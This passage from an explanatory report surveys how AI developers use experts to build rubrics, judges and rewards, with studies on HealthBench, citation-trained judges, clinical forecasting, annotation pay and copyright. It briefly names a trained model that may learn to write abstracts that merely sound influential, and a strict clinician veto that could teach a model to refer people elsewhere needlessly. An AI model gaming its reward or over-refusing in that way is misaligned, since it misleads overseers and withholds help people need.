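Even so, an expert's answer is an imperfect guide to the expert's standard. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the physicians' sample answers in HealthBench did not score highly on the physicians' own rubrics. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) ran a similar check in *RubricRAG* and got an average of only 0.37 out of 1. Physicians can apparently list many more things a good answer should contain than they include in their own. A rubric based on one answer can also be too narrow. When Tkachenko and colleagues had a model look for flaws by comparing answers with an expert's, it turned the expert's particular choices into requirements, which would penalize other good answers.

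### Whether newer methods have closed the gap

Some researchers try to get more use out of a small amount of expert writing. For each new medical question, Dhole and Agichtein's method finds similar questions that already have physicians' rubrics and shows those rubrics to a model as examples for writing a new one. Without examples, the model's rubrics matched the physicians' poorly. The examples improved both the match and the model's ability to tell good answers from bad. Tkachenko and colleagues also showed expert rubrics from other tasks to a model, but saw no improvement. They suggest that the tasks may have differed too much, or that their detailed instructions already covered what the examples could teach.

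Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard started with about 100 examples in which experts graded rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, including whether the new query kept the user's intent and the important names. They combined a judge's score on these criteria with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. The resulting reward distinguished between a model's attempts in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a hit-or-miss reward, and search results improved by up to about 7%. Some of the improvement may come from the finer scale, because the comparison was with the hit-or-miss reward. The test questions were also general rather than financial.

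Tkachenko and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt to do without expert-written criteria. Their method, Rubricon, has a model draft five rubrics for a task, keeps the best one and looks for gaps in it. A model writes a bad answer that the rubric might not catch and another answer that meets every criterion. A separate reviewer looks for faults in both, and any that the rubric missed become new criteria.

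Where an expert would judge whether a criterion is any good, Rubricon relies on the difference between a strong model and a weak one:

edge = share of the strong model's answers that pass − share of the weak model's answers that pass

Rubricon drops any criterion with an edge below −0.10. This works as long as the stronger model is better at what the criterion measures. Suppose clients want a one-page summary, and 40% of the strong model's summaries are that short, compared with 80% of the weak model's. The edge is −0.40, so Rubricon would delete a requirement that a lawyer might insist on.

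On the RubricBench comparisons, Rubricon's rubrics picked the better answer 59.8% of the time. GPT-5.1 wrote those rubrics, and it achieved 83% with human rubrics in the original study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Tkachenko and colleagues counted only comparisons in which the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10, about half of the total. Leaving out the close calls would normally make the task easier, so the result gives no sign that the gap between model-written and human rubrics has narrowed much. However, GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one might write better criteria.

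On four other benchmarks, the researchers ranked eight models' answers with Rubricon's rubrics and again with experts' rubrics. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. Scores from Rubricon's rubrics are therefore still a poor substitute for experts' scores on any single task.

Rubricon's rubrics were more useful for training. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 0.74 on held-out HealthBench questions, up from about 0.61 before training, while a copy trained on the earlier method's rubrics scored 0.71. Rubricon had access to physicians' sample answers when generating these rubrics. The researchers also trained a model on the physicians' own rubrics while choosing their settings, but they do not report its score, so the study does not show how much was lost by replacing those rubrics with generated ones. The researchers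 recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics.

### Citations as a signal of good research

Another approach is to learn from choices professionals made for their own reasons, such as which papers to cite. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

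The table shows how often the larger of the two main models was right. A prediction counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the papers, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
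| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The result for peer reviewers is the most interesting, because they are experts who assess the research itself. Training on citations brought the model closer to their verdicts, even though it had never trained on their scores. Fame doesn't seem to explain the gains, which were still 8 to 12 points in comparisons between papers linked to the same faculty member or papers on closely matched topics.

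A citation count measures how much other researchers use or mention a paper, so papers on popular subjects or with widely applicable methods get higher counts. The count can miss work that becomes influential only years later, and for papers from 2025 it reflects only early attention. Citations also combine the tastes of a whole field, which hides disagreements between individual scientists and, as with pooled lay labels, keeps any bias they share.

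A judge that sees only titles and abstracts also can't assess whether the experiments were sound. In one published example, the model chose a paper on a training algorithm on the grounds that such algorithms stay relevant longer than methods for creating data. This was a good forecast of citations, but the model couldn't check whether the algorithm worked as described.

That weakness matters more when the judge supplies the reward for another model. Tong and colleagues trained a model to propose research ideas that their judge would prefer. Three other language models then compared its ideas with those it had produced before training, and a majority preferred the new ideas 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when an ordinary model with no citation training supplied the reward, so the judge's training on citations accounted for only part of the improvement. Nobody carried out any of the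 proposed research, and the trained model may have learned to write abstracts that merely sound influential.

### Patients' outcomes as a signal of good care

A developer can use hospital records to check a prediction against what happened next. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) took the notes from 702 hospital admissions and split each admission's notes at a random point. A language model read the earlier notes and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. It then answered them using the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions with answers, without any clinician writing a label.

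The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to give a probability for each event. If p is that probability, the reward was

log(p) if the event happened, and log(1 − p) if it did not

This formula encourages honest estimates. If an event has a 25% chance of happening, a forecast of 25% scores −0.56 on average, while a forecast of 10% scores −0.65 and one of 50% scores −0.69.

On 500 held-out questions, training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.13 to 0.04. Before training, its average squared error was 0.199, no better than giving every question the same probability of about 25%. Training lowered this to 0.145, about the same as GPT-5's 0.146. The trained model was also better at identifying the patients most at risk. Events occurred about three times as often among the highest tenth of its predictions as overall.

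Some of these labels, such as a laboratory result or a death, are facts about the patient. But whether a patient receives a transfusion, a drug or a breathing tube depends partly on what the clinicians decide. Correctly predicting one of these treatments shows that the model anticipated the clinicians' decision, but doesn't show whether the decision was right. If a hospital gives too many transfusions, a model trained on its records will learn to predict them.

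Even a model trained on records of deaths can be wrong about who needs treatment. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain warning sign would die without treatment, but doctors treat all of them and only 10% die. A model trained on the records will predict a 10% risk for patients with the sign. The forecast is accurate as long as doctors keep treating these patients, but anyone using it to decide whom to treat might send them home. To learn the effect of treatment, the model would need records of similar patients who did not receive it, or a clinician to explain why the risk was low.

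The other checks on the model were also automatic. To compare the trained model's reasoning with the original model's, Turtel and colleagues used the same language model that had written and answered the questions. It rated the trained model's reasoning higher in 84% of 50 cases. No clinician reviewed the reasoning, and the researchers say the questions and labels need a more rigorous audit.

### How much of the expert's work each substitute covers

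Most of these substitutes still depend on professionals, but they need different things from them.

| Substitute | What it can take over | What still needs expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with an expert's rubric | Checking each new answer against the criteria | Deciding what a good answer requires |
| Model-written rubric based on an expert's answer | Breaking a good answer down into criteria | Writing the answer and recognizing other good ones |
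| Rubric written by a model alone | Listing what the request plainly asks for | Noticing what the request leaves unsaid |
| Citations | Predicting which research other scientists will use | Checking that the research is sound and spotting neglected work |
| Recorded patient outcomes | Estimating how likely an event is under current care | Deciding whether that care is right |

An LLM judge is the most convincing replacement for the expert, because studies have compared the two directly on the same task. PrecepTron suggests that a model can even learn how strictly a panel applies its criteria. But an LLM judge can check only what someone thought to include in the rubric.

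How much work it takes to write rubrics depends on how specific they have to be. A lawyer could write "list any questions the Court left open" once and use it for thousands of rulings. But general criteria have worked less well than specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they applied one fixed rubric to every question, and Dhole and Agichtein found that LLM judges distinguished good answers from bad more reliably with criteria written for each question. For Dewberry, a specific rubric would name the three questions the Court left open. Given the lawyer's general instruction, a model could probably find those questions in the opinion. The lawyer would then only need to write the general rule and check a sample of the results.

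## What this means for recruiting experts

AI developers still need professionals, and a large industry now supplies them. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing hire white-collar workers, usually as contractors, to train models. Mercor started in 2023 and is worth $10 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) lists doctors and lawyers among the recruits, and reports that OpenAI has worked with former investment bankers and with music students at Juilliard. Much of the work consists of small tasks. Fortune (2026) describes contractors who evaluate how well a model writes a financial memo or drafts a legal brief.

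Fortune found Mercor postings that offered from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor claims an average of $86. A posting in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk and plans withdrawals in retirement. AI Productivity, a less reliable source, reports pay of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $21 for general labeling for Meta, which Mercor later cut to $16. Most of these figures are advertised hourly rates, which don't show how many hours of work a contractor gets.

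China's government is promoting the same kind of work. The National Data Administration issued a plan for industry datasets on June 3, 2026, and published it five days later, according to the Jamestown Foundation. One of the plan's six actions addresses "annotation bottlenecks" (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions*, 2026). Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that the plan calls on industry experts to do more annotation, including writing example answers and scoring models' outputs. Workers on Chinese platforms described tasks that could take several hours and generally paid 100 to 500 yuan each. Seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people in annotation (Xinhua, *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*, 2026), but that figure doesn't separate professionals from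 general labelers.

### Which tasks to give an expert

A developer can find out cheaply whether a task needs experts by giving the same 100 cases to a few experts and a few lay people. If the two groups rarely disagree, lay labels are probably good enough. If they often disagree, the developer should look for what the disputed cases have in common and ask a second group of experts to judge the conflicting verdicts without knowing who gave them.

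The trial should include a model judge, because a model may have different priorities from the experts it would replace. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had chosen the better of two AI answers to a scientific question. The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations overall. A one-standard-deviation increase in source variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with four model judges. Unlike the researchers, two of the models also strongly favored longer answers. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers could open the cited papers and the models could not.

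### What $12,000 buys

Suppose an expert costs $120 an hour and a lay annotator $20, and each takes six minutes to choose between two answers. An expert label then costs $12 and a lay label $2. Suppose also that the expert is right 90% of the time and that everyone's mistakes are independent.

| Who labels each case | Cases for $12,000 | Correct if lay people are right 70% of the time | Correct if lay people are right 80% of the time |
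|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Three lay people | 2,000 | 78% | 90% |
| Five lay people | 1,200 | 84% | 94% |
| Nine lay people | 667 | 90% | 98% |

If lay people are each right 70% of the time, it takes nine of them to match the expert, and together they cost one and a half times as much. At 80% accuracy, three are enough, at half the expert's price. A modest difference in lay accuracy can therefore determine which option is cheaper, so it is worth measuring before hiring anyone.

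The table makes the lay panels look better than they are if their members tend to make the same mistakes. An expert can check for this by relabeling 50 cases on which all five members of a panel agreed, at a cost of $600. If the lay people are right 70% of the time, the expert should disagree with about 6 of the 50 verdicts when lay mistakes are independent, but with about 16 when all five members make the same mistake on 10% of all cases.

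The developer may not need 1,000 expert labels. PrecepTron learned to grade like a panel of physicians from 2 to 46 cases per task, although it started from a capable model and its tests were small. The developer could buy labels 50 at a time, train after each batch, and stop when the model's agreement with experts on new cases levels off. Spreading the labels over several experts would be wise, since a model trained on one expert may learn that person's habits. Some cases should go to two or more experts so the developer can measure how much they disagree.

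### Sending experts the disputed cases

Experts' time may also be more useful when spent on cases that are difficult for models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, using a project on mathematics tutoring. Two experienced educators had spent six months labeling tutors' remarks, assigning each one of 29 teaching moves or none. Each week they discussed their disagreements and improved their codebook, the written instructions for applying the labels.

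The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had six models from different companies use it to label 6,595 new remarks by tutors. They measured the models' disagreement on each remark as

disagreement = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the labels chosen) / log₂(number of models)

Here p is the share of models that chose a label. The score is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. A three-to-three split scores 0.39. On an earlier set of 825 remarks that the educators had labeled, models were less accurate on the remarks they disagreed about more, so disagreement helps identify hard cases.

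The educators then tried three ways of improving the first codebook. They edited changes that a model proposed, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, and, without seeing the models' labels, labeled 120 disputed remarks and gave a reason for each label. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook from their answers or reasons. The six models then used each version to label 4,032 other remarks whose labels the educators had already agreed on.

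| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Model's changes, no expert | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts label and explain disputed cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

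At $120 an hour, labeling and explaining the disputed cases would have cost about $680 for both educators, compared with $72,000 for their six months of work. The larger figure relies on the educators' own estimate of 300 hours each, which includes labeling the test data. They explained the disputed cases after those six months and after completing the other two exercises, so experts new to the task might write much less useful explanations.

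The experts' own codebook may also have been at a disadvantage. The educators never changed a label once they had agreed on it, even if they later revised the rule behind it, so some of the correct answers in the test may follow older rules than those in the final codebook.

He and colleagues did not ask the experts to explain 120 randomly chosen remarks, or to label the disputed ones without giving reasons, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from choosing hard cases and how much from the reasons. The study also covers only one project with two experts, and it improved a model's instructions without training the model. Still, having experts correct the model's draft barely improved it, perhaps because they saw the model's proposed rule before they had thought about the cases. That is a reason to be cautious about using experts as editors, even though it seems efficient.

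Disputed cases also can't reveal a mistake that all six models make, such as labeling a remark as encouragement when it gives away the answer. A developer who adopts this method should include some cases on which the models agree.

### What to ask for

Choices are the quickest thing to ask experts for, and they are often enough when the model needs to learn how strict to be. The developer can look for the experts' reasons afterwards by testing which features predict their choices, as Hou and colleagues did, but this test only covers features someone has thought to measure.

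Written reasons are most useful where the choices are ambiguous or examples are scarce. The developer could ask experts for a choice on every case and a reason on one in ten, with more reasons for disputed or unusual cases. For reinforcement learning on open-ended work, experts' time is probably better spent writing rubrics, since models have been much worse at writing criteria than at applying them. Commissioned summaries are harder to justify, because nobody has shown that a current model learns more from them than from the full documents. They make most sense when the product has to write summaries, or when the experts' standard does not appear in existing text.

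### When clinicians disagree

HealthBench is an example of how these decisions work when the aim is for a model to behave well as well as answer correctly. OpenAI built it with help from 262 physicians who between them had practiced in 60 countries (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations and assigned each one between −10 and 10 points.

To deal with differences of opinion, the researchers also created a smaller test from 34 criteria on especially important behavior, such as sending a user to emergency care. They applied a criterion to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it belonged there. Requiring agreement makes the smaller test more reliable but removes the cases on which physicians differ.

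Even with fixed criteria, physicians did not always agree on whether an answer met them. The researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those of other physicians and did the same for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians better than the average physician did in five of the test's seven themes.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated models' replies for safety and advised on what a good reply should do. When clinicians assessed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

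How good 74% agreement is depends on how often the clinicians approved replies. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if each clinician approved half the replies, but only 0.19 if each approved 80%. Developers who publish an agreement rate should therefore also publish the share of replies approved.

Some disagreements between experts come from missing information. One clinician may assume the user is alone, while another assumes a parent is in the next room. The developer can settle this by adding the missing detail to the case. Other disagreements come from different views about good care, such as how soon to suggest a crisis line to someone who mainly wants to talk. Asking more experts won't settle these, so someone has to decide which approach the model should follow and record why.

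A cautious developer may reject any reply that either of two clinicians objects to. Suppose each clinician misses 20% of the dangerous replies and wrongly objects to 15% of the good ones, independently of the other. Together, they would miss only 4% of the dangerous replies but reject 28% of the good ones. A model trained on those verdicts might learn to refer people elsewhere when they would have benefited from a conversation. The rule may be right for replies about suicide but too strict for replies about ordinary sadness.

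### When the model has caught up

Experts can improve a model by example only while they can do something better than it can. HealthBench tested this with three groups of physicians. The first group wrote answers to users without help. The second tried to improve on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, and the third did the same with answers from the April 2025 models. The researchers graded all the answers against the rubrics.

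Physicians who worked without help scored lowest. Those who started from the 2024 models' answers improved the answers' scores. Seven months later, physicians who started from the 2025 models' answers no longer improved the scores on average.

The measure probably understates what the physicians knew, because doctors don't normally write long chat messages and rubrics give credit for each point an answer covers. Later studies found that even the sample answers physicians wrote for HealthBench scored poorly on physicians' own criteria. But a developer who paid physicians to write ideal answers would get this kind of text, and training on it could make a strong model worse.

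A more recent test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measured results without relying on expert opinion. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and to 24 recruited experts. They designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, models matched the best human attempts less than four months before this result.

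Expert data can go out of date quickly in fields where models are improving fast. An expert's choices of experiments, often cited as a matter of judgment or taste that only experience can teach, may still have helped to train a model in early 2026, but by the autumn a model that copied them would probably have become less efficient. Before each purchase, a developer could repeat the HealthBench exercise on a small scale by having experts edit the current model's answers and asking other experts to choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which is which. If those experts don't prefer the edits, the developer should stop buying demonstrations.

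Professionals would still be needed. *TasteVal* used experimental results to judge who had chosen well, but no experiment can determine how a chatbot should weigh a suicidal user's privacy against the need to get help. Members of a profession work out such norms by argument and revise them, and a model doesn't gain the authority to set them by becoming more capable.

Professionals also accept responsibility for their work. A lawyer who files a brief with invented citations can face sanctions. An anonymous contractor who labels 200 briefs takes on no such responsibility. Developers who want accountability would need named professionals to approve the criteria and the evidence that the model meets them.

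Experts can check a model that outperforms them only if they can still recognize its mistakes. A developer can test this by planting errors in some of the answers. If physicians miss most of the planted errors, their approval of the other answers is weak evidence that those answers are correct. The physicians may do better with narrower questions, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient with kidney disease, or with more time and access to the sources.

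### Commissioned summaries or existing ones

Courts, publishers and medical journals already have vast numbers of expert summaries, so a developer may not need to commission any. Some are free to use. US copyright law does not protect the federal government's works, including the Supreme Court's syllabuses, and German law exempts the official headnotes of court decisions.

Private summaries are riskier to use. Editors at Westlaw, a legal search service, write short notes on the points of law in each case. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to build a competing service, bought training questions and answers that another company's lawyers had written using those notes. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the trial judge compared an editor picking out a point of law to a sculptor choosing what to cut from a block of marble. By that reasoning, the selection that makes an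 expert summary worth training on can also give it copyright protection.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI. Two judges in California had ruled for generative AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. A developer who trains a chatbot on a publisher's case notes therefore can't be sure how a court would rule, and the risk is probably greatest if the chatbot replaces the publisher's product.

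Commissioning new summaries avoids some of this risk, provided the writers start from the original documents. ROSS also paid for new material, but its supplier's lawyers did not work only from the originals. Contributors may also submit work that belongs to someone else. A Shenzhen architect told the news site Rest of World, in an interview that Novaknown quotes, that "every task has to come from my actual work." An employer or client might object to that. A developer should ask where each document came from and forbid confidential material, even if this makes the tasks less realistic.

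Existing summaries also follow someone else's standard. The Indian headnotes, for example, fell short of what law experts wanted. A sensible compromise would be to train on free or licensed summaries and pay experts to correct a small sample, focusing on what the originals leave out.

### Why professionals may refuse

Many professionals dislike the idea of training their replacements. Mercor offered the science journalist John Horgan work writing prompts and grading models' reasoning. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), Horgan calls the offer a moral dilemma and says the company pays people by the hour "to help build machines that replace humans".

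Others take the work with reservations. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist who lost his job in 2024, has been critiquing AI-written news articles for Mercor. "I didn't invent AI and I'm not going to uninvent it," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism. A software engineer in Shanghai told Rest of World that people have to keep evolving to avoid being replaced completely.

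In a passage that Longreads reproduces, the journalist Josh Dzieza argues that the work cannot last for any individual, because each job ends once machines can imitate the skill and people take years to develop a new one. The HealthBench and *TasteVal* results support the first reason, at least for demonstrations. Work on norms and checks may last longer, but it needs fewer people.

The contracts can add to the resentment. The user agreement of Siriser, Alibaba's platform for expert trainers, lets the platform reject submissions without paying for them, according to Novaknown. It also allows Alibaba and its partners to sell accepted work without further payment. Platforms need some way to reject careless answers, but an expert who risks losing an evening's pay has a reason to give the answer the reviewer expects instead of their own judgment. Paying for the time spent, and ending the contracts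 of people who are repeatedly careless, would protect quality with less pressure to conform.

Which experts decline to take part also affects what a model learns. Successful practitioners may be too busy for contract work, and those who most distrust AI may decline on principle. The remaining experts could be more tolerant of chatbots giving medical advice than their profession as a whole. A developer can check for this by paying a few established practitioners their usual fees to label some of the same cases, and by asking critics of AI to review the criteria even if they won't help train the model.
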